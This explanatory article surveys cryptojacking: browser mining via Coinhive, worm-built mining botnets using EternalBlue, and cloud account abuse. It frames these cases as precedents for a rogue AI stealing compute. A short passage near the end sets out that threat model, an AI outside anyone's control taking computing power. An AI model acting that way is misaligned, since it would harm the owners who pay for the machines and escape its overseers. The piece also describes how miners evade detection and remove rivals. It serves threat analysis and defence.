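# Cryptojacking and cloud account hijacking as precedents for compute theft by rogue AI

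## What is cryptojacking, and how does stolen computing power make money?

Cryptojacking is mining cryptocurrency on someone else's device or account without permission. Mining means doing heavy computation that keeps a digital currency's records in order, in return for newly issued coins. The thief collects the coins, while the victim pays for the electricity, the wear and any rent on the machine. *A First Look at the Crypto-Mining Malware Ecosystem* (Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil, 2019) traces the practice to bitcoin's beginnings in 2009 and dates its growth to 2014.

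Charles O. Parks III of Omaha, Nebraska, ran a large operation of this kind between January and August 2021. He used various names and company affiliations to open numerous accounts with two cloud providers, which rent out computers over the internet. He told one that he was building an online training company for 10,000 simultaneous students, persuaded both to raise his computing limits, and left the bills unpaid. According to *Crypto Influencer Sentenced to Prison for Multi-Million Dollar “Cryptojacking” Scheme* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of New York), the computing was worth more than $3.5 million and the coins he mined with it nearly $1 million. In August 2025 a federal judge in Brooklyn sentenced him to a year and a day in prison.

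Parks got his computing by lying, while most of the thieves in this history broke in or used stolen passwords. The economics are the same either way. Using $3.5 million of computing to make $1 million is profitable only if someone else pays for the computing.

### One stolen processor-hour

Suppose a thief controls one fast desktop processor for one hour and sets it to mine Monero (XMR), the usual choice of illegal miners.

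A cryptocurrency records its transactions in a public ledger, the blockchain, and miners compete to add the next block of transactions. To win, a miner has to run the block's data through a hash function, a calculation that turns any input into a random-looking number, and get a result below a set target. Because there is no shortcut, the miner changes a small part of the block and tries again, millions or billions of times. Anyone else can check the winning answer with a single calculation. This system is called proof of work, and the number of tries per second is the hash rate. CoinCalculators' *RandomX Algorithm* lists a desktop processor at about 22,000 hashes per second on Monero's puzzle, so a stolen hour on that processor gives the miner about 79 million tries.

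The value of those tries depends on how many other miners are making. Monero's technical specifications set the interval between blocks at two minutes and the reward at 0.6 XMR, and the software adjusts the difficulty after every block to keep that pace. The whole network was making about 7.17 billion tries per second on 26 October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Monero Hashrate Reaches 7.17 GH/s, 4.9% Below January Peak* (2026). Our processor supplies about three millionths of that, so its chance of winning a block in the hour is roughly one in 11,000. Mining alone, it would take fifteen months, on average, to earn a single reward.

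Few miners have that patience, so most join a mining pool. The pool gives each member part of the work, accepts near-misses as evidence of effort, and splits every reward in proportion to that effort. Eskandari, Leoutsarakos and colleagues (2018) point out in *A first look at browser-based cryptojacking* that a pool cannot raise anyone's average earnings. It replaces rare, large payouts with frequent, small ones. MiningBoard's *Monero (XMR) mining* lists 71 pools for Monero, some of which charge fees of up to about 1%.

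The mining program on the victim's machine carries an identifier, usually the thief's wallet address, so that the pool can credit the thief. The thief then has to convert the coins into money. Parks moved his through cryptocurrency exchanges, a marketplace for digital collectibles, an online payment provider and ordinary bank accounts before buying a Mercedes.

The income from the hour is then simple to work out:

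income per hour = (machine's hash rate ÷ network's hash rate) × coins issued per hour × price of a coin

Thirty blocks an hour at 0.6 XMR make 18 XMR. Monero stood at $394.13 on 30 November 2026, according to finanzen.ch's *Monero* (2026). So:

(22,000 ÷ 7,170,000,000) × 18 × $394.13 ≈ $0.022

That is 2.2 cents before the pool's fee. The price and hash rate used here are from five weeks apart, but this makes little difference. CoinWarz's *Monero Hashrate Chart* gives both for the same moment in May 2026 ($388.24 and 6.52 billion hashes per second), and those figures yield 2.4 cents.

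By this formula, a single machine earns very little. Some pools pay out only once a miner has earned 0.25 XMR, which would take our processor about six months and a thousand such processors about four and a half hours. The network issues coins at a fixed pace, so stolen machines reduce the other miners' shares rather than adding to the supply. Monero's daily issue of 432 XMR was worth about $170,000 at that price, which is the most that all miners, including cryptojackers, could have earned from new coins in a day.

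### Why thieves left bitcoin for Monero

Bitcoin was once mined on home computers too. Eskandari and colleagues report that a user known as ArtForz mined the first block on a graphics processor in July 2010, and that by mid-2012 companies were selling ASICs, chips built to do only one computation. As the network's hash rate soared, blocks became harder to find. The paper cites an estimate that a desktop processor making 10 million bitcoin hashes per second would need 425 years to find a block.

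That estimate is now far out of date. Bitcoin's network passed 1,000 exahashes (a billion trillion tries) per second in October 2026, according to Exame's *Dificuldade de minerar bitcoin atinge o maior nível em 7 meses* (2026). At that level, the same processor would take about 1.9 billion years to mine a block alone. In a pool, it would earn one cent every 83 years, based on the daily income per exahash per second in EconoTimes' *Bitcoin Mining Revenue Per EH/s Falls 14.2% to $33,095 a Day* (2026). A processor ten times as fast would still need eight years to earn a cent, so a thief would make almost nothing even with free electricity.

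Trail of Bits' *State of the Art Proof-of-Work* (2019) explains that once a chip can mine far more efficiently than an ordinary processor, ordinary processors can't compete economically. To keep them in use, a coin needs a puzzle that suits them. Monero, launched in April 2014, originally used a puzzle that needed about 2 megabytes of very fast storage for each attempt, which fits in a modern processor's cache but which specialised chips handled badly. Since November 2019 it has used RandomX, which generates a random program of about 256 instructions for every hash and runs it against 2 gigabytes of data in memory. Since the program is different each time, chip designers have no fixed calculation to build for. Even graphics processors do poorly. CoinCalculators lists one at about 5,500 hashes per second, a quarter of the desktop processor's speed.

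Monero's resistance to specialised mining machines is imperfect. WhatToMine's *Monero (XMR)* lists one such machine, the Bitmain Antminer X5, that makes 212,000 hashes per second, about as many as ten desktop processors. That advantage is small enough that ordinary machines can still compete.

Monero also attracts criminals because it conceals amounts and wallet addresses by default, as CoinGape's *KuCoin Announces Monero (XMR) Delisting, Sets December 31 Withdrawal Deadline* explains, whereas most blockchains show both publicly. Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil give this and the arrival of ASICs as the two reasons criminals moved away from bitcoin. Monero's mining puzzle probably matters more than its privacy. Privacy helps a thief keep the money, but a thief would make hardly any without a puzzle that ordinary machines can work on. Eskandari and colleagues also noted as early as 2018 that researchers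 had found Monero's concealment weaker than claimed, and Parks mined Ether and Litecoin alongside Monero.

### Where thieves find the machines

The easiest place to steal computing power is a web browser. The thief needs only a mining script on a page that people visit. The site's owner may put it there, or an attacker may insert it into the page, an advertisement or a plug-in that thousands of sites share. The mining stops when the visitor closes the page. It uses the visitor's electricity and slows their computer, but so slightly that few would ever trace the cause. A service called Coinhive made browser mining popular from September 2017. RandomX has since made it nearly impossible, because the puzzle needs more memory than a web page can use well. According to its documentation, RandomX is also unsuitable for many small devices for similar reasons.

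Malware lasts longer, but the thief has to get it onto the victim's computer and keep it there, which means evading antivirus software and not slowing the machine so much that the owner investigates. Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil describe programs that mine only when the processor is idle, or that slow down when the owner opens the Task Manager. On the underground forums they studied, a Monero miner disguised to avoid detection cost $35 on average, and one service built custom miners for $13. Getting the software onto many machines costs more, and some gangs pay other criminals to do it. Until someone notices the malware, the owner pays higher electricity bills and the hardware wears out faster.

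Cloud accounts differ from both because the thief may not need to find machines. Some gangs break into existing servers through unpatched software or guessable passwords, but a thief with cloud credentials (the passwords, access keys or tokens that control an account) can start new machines, up to the provider's quota. The thief loses access when the customer or the provider notices the usage. The account holder receives the bill, but if there is no genuine customer behind the account, as with Parks, the provider bears the cost.

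For *A Floating Battleground*, Fuentes, Hilt and colleagues at the security company Trend Micro ran a common Monero miner on their own cloud server to measure its effect on a victim. Average processor use rose from 13% to 100%, the monthly cost rose from about $20 to $130, and the website on the same server became slow or unusable. They consider the bill the least of the damage, because a business loses more from a failing website and the security hole that let in a miner can also let in ransomware. Some gangs that sell access to hacked servers mine on them while they wait for a buyer. Others compete for the same machines. A group that Trend Micro calls Outlaw, for example, added a script that removes rival gangs' miners before installing its own.

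### The thief's profit rule

An honest miner keeps a machine running only while its coins are worth more than the electricity it uses, and in the long run they must also cover the hardware. The margin is thin. In a WhatToMine snapshot from about October 2025, the Antminer X5 earned $6.25 a day and cleared $3.01 after electricity, which implies a power price of 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. At 20 cents, it would have lost 23 cents a day, even before counting its purchase price. Assuming the desktop computer draws an ordinary 200 watts, the 2.2 cents an hour its processor earns cover the electricity only where power costs less than about 11 cents per kilowatt-hour.

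For the thief those costs drop out, and a different condition takes their place:

machines × hours of access × income per machine-hour > cost of getting in

The thief's earnings don't depend on the price of electricity, because someone else pays for it. Fuentes and colleagues make the same point about the cloud, where mining on ordinary processors is less profitable than mining on graphics processors but becomes viable once someone else pays for the power. They call the arrangement "a license to print money", which is fair, although each processor earns little. A thousand desktop processors held for a day would earn about $520, or 52 cents each. If Monero lost nine-tenths of its value and the network's hash rate stayed the same, honest miners with ordinary power bills would lose money, while the thief would still make $52. Without a power bill, even a few hours on a stolen server can be worth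 having. Mining also starts to earn within minutes, whereas a data thief has to find something valuable and then sell it.

The rule also explains why the theft is so wasteful. Someone who pays nothing for computing has no reason to limit their use of it, except to avoid being noticed. In Trend Micro's test, the server's owner paid an extra $110 a month. If that server had hashed as fast as our desktop processor, a generous assumption for a machine that normally costs $20 a month, the thief would have made about $16 a month at late-2026 prices. The cost ratio, which is the victim's bill divided by the thief's income, would be at least seven. For Parks it was about three and a half.

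### From coins to AI models

For years, mining was the obvious way to make money from stolen computing power, because it needs no customers and runs on almost any computer. Thieves can also use stolen computing power to run AI models. Running a trained model to produce output is called inference, as distinct from the training that created the model. Large models mostly run on GPUs, the graphics processors mentioned above, which do many simple calculations at once. Many people pay a company to run the model for them and identify themselves with an API key, a string of characters the company uses to determine whom to charge. Anyone who steals the key can use the model at the owner's expense. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, so anyone with suitable machines can run it without a key or the developer's consent.

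A rogue AI is an AI system that acts outside the control of any person or organisation. It would need computing power to run, and would have to steal it unless it could pay for it or someone provided it. Does stealing compute to run an AI follow the same pattern as stealing it to mine cryptocurrency?

Cryptojacking may not be a perfect match for compute theft by a rogue AI. Miners profited from ordinary processors, and Fuentes and colleagues observed that most cloud machines had no GPU, so much of what the gangs stole would be poorly suited to running a large model. Miners also share a fixed daily issue of coins, so each machine earns less as more join, and the coins have to pass through a pool and usually an exchange before they can buy anything. An AI that steals computing power to run itself uses it directly, and the value of each hour depends on what the AI can do in that time. Still,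 almost the same rule determines the thief's gain in both cases, because someone else pays for the electricity and the machines, and the gain depends on how many machines the thief can reach and for how long.

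## What happened when websites mined in their visitors' browsers?

The idea of mining in a web page is almost as old as bitcoin. Eskandari and colleagues found people discussing it in 2011 as a replacement for advertisements, and several programmers wrote bitcoin miners in JavaScript, the language web pages use to run programs in a browser. Specialised chips soon made those miners worthless. The attorney general of New Jersey objected that one of them, Tidbit, used people's computers without their consent, and its developers agreed to shut it down in May 2015.

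The German service Coinhive revived browser mining on 14 September 2017. It offered website owners a ready-made miner for Monero, a cryptocurrency that ordinary processors could still mine, and ran the mining pool behind it. According to the security news site KrebsOnSecurity (2018), Coinhive's founder had also started pr0gramm, a German image board. *Web-based Cryptojacking in the Wild* (Musch, Wressnegger and colleagues, 2018) describes the board as the miner's first testing ground, where it was meant to give users another way to pay.

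### A few lines of code and a key

To use Coinhive, a website owner pasted a few lines of code into a page. Those lines loaded the miner and gave it a site key, which identified the account to credit. When somebody opened the page, the miner started a background task on each core of their processor and opened a connection to Coinhive's servers. The hashing ran in WebAssembly, a compact program format that became a web standard in 2017 and runs much faster than JavaScript.

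Like other mining pools, Coinhive measured each browser's work by counting its near-misses. If one try in 256 produced a near-miss on average, the server credited the site key with 256 tries for each near-miss it received. Coinhive kept 30% of the block rewards, far more than an ordinary pool's fee, and paid its account holders the other 70% at a set rate per million tries.

A Coinhive key had no visible link to a wallet, and one account could hold many keys. Coinhive paid the holder of whichever key was in the page, who could be the website's owner or someone who had broken into the site.

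The miner used the visitor's whole processor unless the page set a limit. Bijmans, Booij and Doerr found in *Inadvertently Making Cyber Criminals Rich* (2019) that people who set a limit often chose 70%, which kept most of the income without slowing the visitor's computer too obviously.

### Could mining replace advertising?

Three days after Coinhive launched, visitors caught the file-sharing site The Pirate Bay running it, in some cases with their processors at full load. The site's operators admitted they were testing it and asked visitors whether they would prefer advertisements. In a poll by the technology site Bleeping Computer, cited by Eskandari and colleagues, many users said they would accept mining if it replaced advertisements. Ad blockers still began blocking Coinhive on 21 September, and on 16 October the company released AuthedMine, a version that started only after the visitor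 agreed.

Few website owners used AuthedMine, which asked visitors for permission before mining. When Bijmans and colleagues crawled 1.77 million sites around the start of 2019, they found 227 that carried it and 10,100 that mined without asking. Another 2,477 carried JSEcoin, a rival that also asked first but mined its own coin.

Researchers disagreed about what would count as consent. Musch and colleagues held that a notice or an off switch was not enough if the mining had already begun, and compared this with the European Union's rule that websites need a clear affirmative action before they track people. Eskandari and colleagues were less sure that even a click would settle it. They doubted that visitors would understand what they were paying in electricity and wear, although they added that people hardly understand what they give up to advertisers. Some police forces took a harder line.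 Japan's arrested 16 people in 2018 on suspicion of mining on other people's computers, as Varlioglu, Ozer and colleagues (2020) note in *Is Cryptojacking Dead after Coinhive Shutdown?*

Mining also paid less than advertising. Musch and colleagues compared the two for Pornhub, a video site that publishes its traffic. It had 81 million visitors a day, who stayed about ten minutes each. With Coinhive it could have earned about $50,000 a day, compared with $81,000 from advertisements at a typical rate of one dollar per thousand views. On those figures, a visitor would have to stay 16 minutes for mining to earn as much as a single advertisement. Bijmans and colleagues cite a more favourable estimate, by Papadopoulos and others, in which mining overtakes advertising after a little more than five minutes, but visits to the mining sites that Musch and colleagues studied lasted only about three minutes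 on average.

Coinhive also ran a short-link service that showed visitors a progress bar while their browsers mined, then sent them to the destination when the bar was full. *Digging into Browser-based Crypto Mining* (Rüth, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2018) found 1.7 million such links, about 85% of them created by ten users. Most required 1,024 hashes or fewer, which took a laptop up to 51 seconds. At the rate Coinhive was paying in May 2018, a thousand visitors computing 1,024 hashes each would have earned the link's creator about 1.3 cents.

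### Hacked sites, shared scripts and routers

Coinhive paid whoever owned the key in a page's mining code, so criminals put their own keys into other people's pages. On 13 October 2017, the browsers of visitors to PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site, began mining for hackers who had got in through a misconfigured cloud server. The code stayed up for at least four hours.

Attackers could reach many websites faster by altering an outside script the sites shared than by breaking into each one. Eskandari and colleagues describe two such attacks. On 23 November 2017 somebody altered the code of LiveHelpNow, a customer-chat tool, and nearly 1,500 websites started mining. In February 2018 an attacker did the same to Browsealoud, a tool that reads pages aloud to people who have trouble reading them. This put miners on about 4,200 sites, including those of the UK's data-protection regulator,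 parts of the National Health Service and Manchester City Council. In January 2018 some advertisements on YouTube also mined for nearly a week in Japan, France, Taiwan, Italy and Spain.

Bijmans and colleagues measured how much of the mining was organised in this way. They grouped sites that shared a key, a server or some other distinctive feature, and called any group of more than five a campaign. They found 204 campaigns, which covered 57% of the mining sites. The largest, on 987 sites, spread through add-ons for WordPress, a program for running websites. Another used a business platform called Bitrix24 and reached 855 sites, including the Belarusian education ministry's.

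In the widest attack, in the summer of 2018, criminals took over MikroTik routers, which pass traffic between networks, and made them add Coinhive's script to web pages on their way to the reader, without involving the websites. Trend Micro's *Over 200,000 MikroTik Routers Compromised in Cryptojacking Campaign* puts the number of routers at more than 200,000, while Security Affairs' *Hundreds of thousands MikroTik Routers involved in massive Coinhive cryptomining campaign* reports an estimate of about 170,000. Internet providers and large organisations used the routers, so the attack reached people who had never owned one. It also attracted attention, and the attackers soon cut back to mining only on the error pages that the routers produced.

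By March 2018, several security firms had named Coinhive the top threat to web users, according to KrebsOnSecurity. KrebsOnSecurity also found Coinhive's operators reluctant to take steps that might curb the abuse. Coinhive collected its 30% share whether or not the key belonged to the site's owner.

### How many sites mined

The earliest counts came from text searches. Eskandari and colleagues searched an index of website source code for the name of Coinhive's script and found it on 30,611 sites in December 2017. Its nearest rival, JSEcoin, was on 1,131. *End-to-End Analysis of In-Browser Cryptojacking* (2018) also reports Coinhive on about 82% of the cryptojacking sites in its dataset. Text searches miss miners with other names and count scripts that no longer work.

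In 2018, Musch and colleagues opened the front page of each of the million most popular websites, as ranked by the web-traffic company Alexa, in a real browser and measured the processor load from each function in the page's code. After five seconds on each page, they had 4,627 suspicious sites. They watched each of those for another 30 seconds without interacting with the page, and counted it as an active miner if a single function kept up a load of 10% or more. They found 1,939 active miners, about one in 500 of the million sites. They then took fingerprints of the mining code and searched the first crawl for matches, which added 567 sites where the miner was broken, delayed or waiting for a click.

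Rüth and colleagues crawled the same ranking at about the same time, in the first half of May 2018, and found only 737 sites with recognisable mining code. Their count was probably lower partly because they gave most pages only a few seconds to load the code. That winter, Bijmans and colleagues found 648 miners on the Alexa list, a fall of two-thirds from the higher count but only about a tenth from Rüth's.

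Popular sites also aren't representative of the web. In a random sample of 48.9 million domains, about a fifth of the web, Bijmans and colleagues found 5,190 active miners, or one site in about 9,000. They took this as a sign that mining is concentrated on sites with many visitors, which is surely true. But the crawl ran from January to 3 April 2019, and Coinhive's miners stopped working on 8 March, so the share of sites with miners was probably somewhat higher before then.

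### What the sites earned

Estimates of a website owner's income from mining range from $7.69 in three months to $50,208 a day. The last column below shows each income divided by the time visitors spent on the pages.

| Case | Visitor-hours | Income | Per visitor-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coinhive's own projection for a site with 10 to 20 visitors at all times | 7,200–14,400 a month | $101 a month | 0.7–1.4 cents |
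| 11,000 parked domains (addresses with no real website), measured by Eskandari and colleagues | about 700 in three months | $7.69 in three months | 1.1 cents |
| Average mining site, estimated by Musch and colleagues | 1,550 a day | $5.80 a day | 0.4 cents |
| Pornhub, if it had mined, estimated by Musch and colleagues | 13.5 million a day | $50,208 a day | 0.4 cents |

The hourly rates are close. Monero was worth about $320 to $340 in the first two cases and $225 in the others, by which time the network had grown, so each hash earned fewer coins. The totals differ because of the size of the audience and how long it stayed. The parked domains received 105,580 visits, but the average visit lasted 24 seconds.

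Researchers usually had to estimate how many people visited a site, how long they stayed and how fast their devices mined. Musch and colleagues took the number and length of visits from SimilarWeb, a company that estimates web traffic, and assumed 80 hashes per second for every visitor. In their own tests, a cheap phone computed 12 hashes per second and a workstation 149. They also assumed that the miners ran at full speed, although the most common load they observed was between 50% and 70%.

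Rüth and colleagues were able to identify Coinhive's blocks without guessing. Monero's blockchain does not show who mined a block, but Coinhive had to send visitors' browsers the block they were working on. The researchers requested new work from Coinhive's servers every half-second for four weeks and compared it with the next block the network accepted. The work contained a fingerprint of the block's transactions, including the payment to the miner, so a match proved that Coinhive had mined the block.

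Coinhive mined 1.18% of Monero's blocks over the four weeks, earning 1,271 XMR. At $120 a coin, that came to about $150,000 a month, of which website owners and hackers received about $105,000. An even split among the 30,611 sites in the December count would have given each about $3.40 a month.

This total is a check on the other estimates. If Musch and colleagues' average held for all 1,939 of their active sites, those sites would have received about 50 XMR a day, but Coinhive was paying out only about 32. Some of the sites used other services, which could explain the difference, but the assumed hash rate looks high. The Pornhub figure is hypothetical, and Coinhive would have had to mine seven times as much as it did to pay it.

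Coinhive's 1.18% was also down from a peak. In its first week, in September 2017, the company reported briefly reaching 5% of the network's hash rate.

### Why blocklists missed so many miners

The usual defence was a blocklist, a list of web addresses and file names that an ad blocker refuses to load. Musch and colleagues checked three lists against their 2,506 sites. The best, from a browser extension called MinerBlock, caught 56%, and the other two caught 41% and 42%. Rüth and colleagues found that NoCoin, one of the same lists, caught only 18% of the miners they detected on the Alexa sites and 33% of those on .org domains. The list probably did better in practice, because they applied it only to the first 65 kilobytes of each page, whereas an ad blocker checks every file the page requests.

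NoCoin also raised false alarms. It flagged 993 of the Alexa sites, of which 129 contained mining code in WebAssembly. One of its rules matched an advertising network for games.

A website owner or attacker could get past a blocklist by hosting a copy of the script under a different name, but the calculation was much harder to disguise. Musch and colleagues sorted the miners' JavaScript into 23 families, but the underlying WebAssembly was nearly identical across them because almost every miner reused Coinhive's version of the hash function. Rüth and colleagues therefore fingerprinted the WebAssembly itself, and found up to 5.7 times as many miners as the blocklist did. Another detector, MineSweeper, looked for the heavy use of the processor's cache that Monero's puzzle then required.

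Some detectors look for heavy processor use, but Musch and colleagues admit that a miner can stay under any threshold by working more slowly. A slower miner earns less, though, and visits were already too short to earn much. The researchers suggested that browsers give each tab a budget of processor time and slow the tab down or warn the user when it runs out.

### Why browser mining collapsed

Monero peaked at about $400 at the start of 2018 and had fallen to $120 when Rüth and colleagues wrote later that year. Coinhive's 30% share of the coins it mined in those four weeks was worth about $45,000 at the lower price, and would have been worth about $150,000 at the peak. Blocking had been limiting Coinhive for longer than the fall in price had. Eskandari and colleagues saw its spread slow as ad blockers and organisations began to block it, and the Opera browser added a blocklist in January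 2018. Using traffic samples from a large network operator, Bijmans and colleagues saw connections to all the mining services decline after the summer of 2018.

On 26 February 2019 Coinhive announced that its miners would stop on 8 March. It said the service "isn't economically viable anymore" and blamed a change in Monero's mining puzzle and the fall in Monero's price. According to Varlioglu and colleagues, the price fell 85% in a year.

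Their study is the usual evidence for the effect of the closure. In the autumn of 2019 they visited 2,770 sites that another team had caught mining in February 2018 and found 24 still mining, a fall of 99%. But Bijmans and colleagues had checked the same list on 12 February 2019, two weeks before the announcement, and only 340 of the 2,435 sites they could reach were still mining. The two teams used different detectors, so the comparison is rough, but the closure can account for only about one in nine of the sites that stopped. Most had been cleaned up, gone offline or given up mining while Coinhive was still running.

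Coinhive's closure ended most of the browser mining that remained. Bijmans and colleagues kept revisiting the sites in their crawl until May 2019, and saw Coinhive's miners disappear on 8 March with no rush to replace them. Two rivals, CryptoLoot and CoinImp, gained a little only when Coinhive took its files offline and pages began to show errors. The researchers concluded that many site owners had never installed the miner themselves, and so lost no income when it stopped. Most of the hackers who had installed it did not return to install another.

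*Cryptojacking in the post-Coinhive era* (2019), by the security company Malwarebytes, reports that criminals who broke into websites were now using them for fake software updates, or to steal card numbers from online shops, instead of mining. Malwarebytes was still blocking 50,000 requests a day to Coinhive's defunct servers, from pages and routers that nobody had cleaned, and more than a million a day to CryptoLoot.

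A few sites kept mining. Varlioglu and colleagues found the scripts from their 24 survivors on 632 websites in all. Musch and colleagues had estimated in 2018 that one of the survivors, the film site cinecalidad.to, earned about $340 a day, the most of any site in their estimates. Its miner raised a test computer's processor from 47°C to 85°C. The site had millions of visitors a year, who stayed on the page to watch films. Monero's switch to RandomX that November stopped web pages from mining Monero, the main coin, but not necessarily other coins. Musch and colleagues had also found browser miners for Electroneum and Bytecoin, which used Monero's old puzzle in 2018.

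## How did worms build large mining botnets?

A browser miner stopped mining when the visitor closed the page, so criminals who wanted a machine to mine for months had to install the miner on it. From 2017 several gangs did this with worms, programs that copy themselves from one computer to the next without anyone clicking on anything. The machines each gang infected formed a botnet, a set of computers that one operator controls.

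### One flaw, many machines

The best-known of these gangs used EternalBlue, a hacking tool built by the US National Security Agency. It exploits a flaw in SMB, the part of Windows that shares files between computers, and lets an attacker run commands on a machine without a password or any action by its user. Microsoft released a patch in March 2017. On 14 April a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the tool, after which anyone could use it against unpatched computers.

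Once a worm has broken into a machine this way, it installs a copy of itself, and the copy starts looking for more machines. Its early growth follows a simple rule:

new infections per day ≈ infected machines × addresses each one tries per day × share of addresses that are vulnerable

The internet's older addressing system, still in general use, has about 4.3 billion addresses. In September 2018 at least 919,000 servers were still vulnerable to EternalBlue, according to figures TechCrunch took from Shodan, a search engine for exposed computers. That is about one address in 4,700, so a machine trying ten random addresses a second would find a vulnerable server roughly every eight minutes. Growth slows as owners install the patch and the worm runs out of uninfected machines.

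Inside an organisation the share of vulnerable machines can be much higher, and some worms can also spread there using stolen passwords. CrowdStrike's *WannaMine Cryptomining* (2018) describes a worm that first tries passwords stolen from the machine it is on, and uses EternalBlue only if they fail. One unpatched computer can therefore give it access to patched ones. In September 2018 the same worm reached more than 1,000 machines in a day at one multinational company.

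### Adylkuzz, WannaMine and Smominru

Adylkuzz was the earliest of the EternalBlue miners. Proofpoint's *Adylkuzz Cryptocurrency Mining Malware Spreading for Weeks Via EternalBlue/DoublePulsar* dates it to 2 May 2017 at the latest and possibly to 24 April, ten days after the leak. On 12 May WannaCry, a worm that used the same tool, began locking computers around the world for ransom. Proofpoint's researchers connected a vulnerable computer to the internet to catch WannaCry, but within 20 minutes Adylkuzz had infected the computer and started mining. They repeated the test several times with the same result.

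Adylkuzz was not strictly a worm, because it could not spread by itself, as SonicWall's *Attackers use EternalBlue exploit to enroll Adylkuzz mining botnet* notes. Its operators scanned the internet from more than 20 servers and installed the miner wherever they could break in. Proofpoint's first estimate, quoted in SC Magazine's *Cryptocurrency miner Adylkuzz attack could be bigger than WannaCry*, was that it might have infected more machines than WannaCry. By then, Avast had blocked 92,000 Adylkuzz attacks on its customers and 250,000 WannaCry attacks, according to its *Meet Adylkuzz*. Those counts don't show which infected more machines, because every WannaCry victim went on to attack other machines and Adylkuzz's victims did not.

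Panda Security first spotted WannaMine in October 2017, according to TechTarget's *WannaMine cryptojacker targets unpatched EternalBlue flaw*. The security companies CrowdStrike and Cybereason studied it inside their clients' networks, but neither estimated the size or income of the whole botnet. At one CrowdStrike client, overloaded processors made nearly all systems unusable. Packet Storm's *Unpatched Systems Continue To Fall To WannaMine Worm* reports that WannaMine infected dozens of domain controllers, the servers that check passwords for a whole network, at Cybereason's client. Serper's *WannaMine Cryptominer that uses EternalBlue still active* adds that the worm changed power settings so that the computers never went to sleep.

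More is known about Smominru, also called MyKings, which mostly infected Windows servers. For Proofpoint's *Smominru Monero mining botnet making millions for operators*, researchers took over addresses that the infected machines contacted for instructions and counted the machines that connected, a method known as sinkholing. They measured the botnet's income by looking up the gang's wallets at its mining pool. Despite Monero's privacy, most large pools show anyone who enters a wallet address how much that wallet has earned, as Unit 42's *The Rise of the Cryptocurrency Miners* explains. A year and a half later, Guardicore researchers got into one of the gang's servers and found a log of its victims, which Harpaz (2019) describes in *The Massive Propagation Of The Smominru Botnet*. Sophos (2019) counted the public internet addresses of infected machines.

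| Botnet and date | Infected machines | Mining income | Source of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adylkuzz, April–May 2017 | hundreds of thousands (early estimate) | about $43,000 to three wallets, or some 1,600 XMR at $27 each | SC Magazine for machines; Proofpoint, from pool records, for income |
| WannaMine, September 2018 | about 2,000 at one company | no estimate | Cybereason, in Packet Storm |
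| Smominru, early 2018 | more than 526,000 | about 8,900 XMR in total; 24 XMR ($8,500) a day | Proofpoint, from the sinkhole and pool records |
| Smominru, August 2019 | 90,000 during the month | no estimate | Harpaz, from the gang's log |
| Smominru, December 2019 | about 43,900 | about $300 a day | Sophos, from public addresses |

Proofpoint judged from the hash rate that Smominru was about twice the size of Adylkuzz. If the two botnets ran on similar machines, Adylkuzz had about 260,000 of them, which fits the early estimate.

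Smominru earned only about 1.6 cents per machine per day in early 2018 and 0.7 cents in December 2019. SecurityWeek reports an estimate from the security company Talos that 1,000 infected systems would earn about $90,000 a year. That is 25 cents per machine per day, 15 times what Smominru was earning when Proofpoint measured it. The gap probably exists partly because most of Smominru's machines were small. Harpaz found that they mainly had one to four processor cores. A sinkhole also counts machines whose miner isn't running. The number of machines in a botnet is therefore a poor guide to its operator's computing power.

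Sophos gives Smominru's lifetime earnings as about 9,000 XMR. This is almost certainly too low, because the botnet had already mined 8,900 XMR by early 2018 and was adding 24 a day. Even so, Smominru produced only a small share of the Monero mined by malware. By about mid-2018, Unit 42 had traced nearly 800,000 XMR to wallets found in mining malware.

### Why mine instead of demanding a ransom?

WannaCry and Adylkuzz used the same tool in the same month. WannaCry had to reveal itself to demand a ransom, but Adylkuzz needed no action from its victims and could run unnoticed. It ran for at least ten days before Proofpoint found it by accident. Several large organisations blamed WannaCry for network trouble at the time, but Proofpoint suspected Adylkuzz because nobody had received a ransom note.

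A miner that doesn't obviously disrupt a computer can also go unnoticed and keep earning for a long time, which CrowdStrike's *What's in Your Wallet* gives as the reason criminals took up mining. Ransomware victims usually pay only once, if they pay at all.

Mining also suits worms because they attack whatever machines they can reach. Smominru's victims included universities, medical firms and even security companies. Many of the infected machines must have held nothing that a data thief could sell or that an owner would pay much to recover, but a miner earns something on all of them.

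Mining botnets are also hard to police. Sophos' *Cryptocurrency mining malware landscape* notes that decentralised currencies are hard for the authorities to investigate or disrupt. The damage is spread over so many owners that few have a loss worth reporting. Sophos' *Hiding malware downloads in Taylor Swift pics* (2019) acknowledges that it is easy to dismiss a botnet like MyKings as unimportant next to gangs demanding millions in ransom.

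Operators could mine and steal at the same time, and Smominru's did. Gen Digital's *The King is Dead, Long Live MyKings!* reports that they made at least $24 million since 2019, but very little of that can have come from mining. At the $300 a day that Sophos reported, mining would have brought in about $110,000 a year. The Record's *A malware botnet has made more than $24.7 million since 2019* traces the money to a part of the malware that waits for the user to copy a wallet address and replaces it with the gang's own, so that the payment goes to the gang. The coins were Bitcoin, Ether and Dogecoin, not Monero. Mining seems to have given the gang a modest, dependable income while it looked for something more profitable.

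### Why miners remove their rivals

Unlike thieves who copy the same file, miners on the same processor have to share it, so two miners each earn about half as much as one would alone. They also slow the machine further, which makes the owner more likely to investigate. A gang that gets into a machine therefore has good reason to remove rival miners and close the security hole it used to get in.

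Once installed, Adylkuzz blocked SMB connections, which stopped anyone else from using the same flaw. Proofpoint thinks this may have limited WannaCry's spread. WannaMine shut down programs connected to mining pools on the usual ports, and used a different port itself. Smominru deleted rivals' programs and scheduled tasks, changed the passwords on accounts the rivals had set up, and blocked connections that other attackers might use.

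Trend Micro's *Why Organizations Should Take Cloud-Based Cryptocurrency-Mining Attacks Seriously* attributes much of the improvement in the gangs' methods to this competition. The machine's owner gains little from the competition, since the winning miner stays and may also shut down the owner's programs.

### From old Windows servers to AI clusters

Gangs have used the same approach on servers that run Linux, the most common operating system in the cloud. According to Trend Micro, Outlaw guesses passwords and exploits known flaws, while Kinsing and 8220 can exploit many flaws. TeamTNT relies more on stolen credentials. Attackers can also get in through the services that start containers, which are packages holding a program and everything it needs to run. If the owner leaves such a service open to the internet without a password, an attacker can use it to run a miner.

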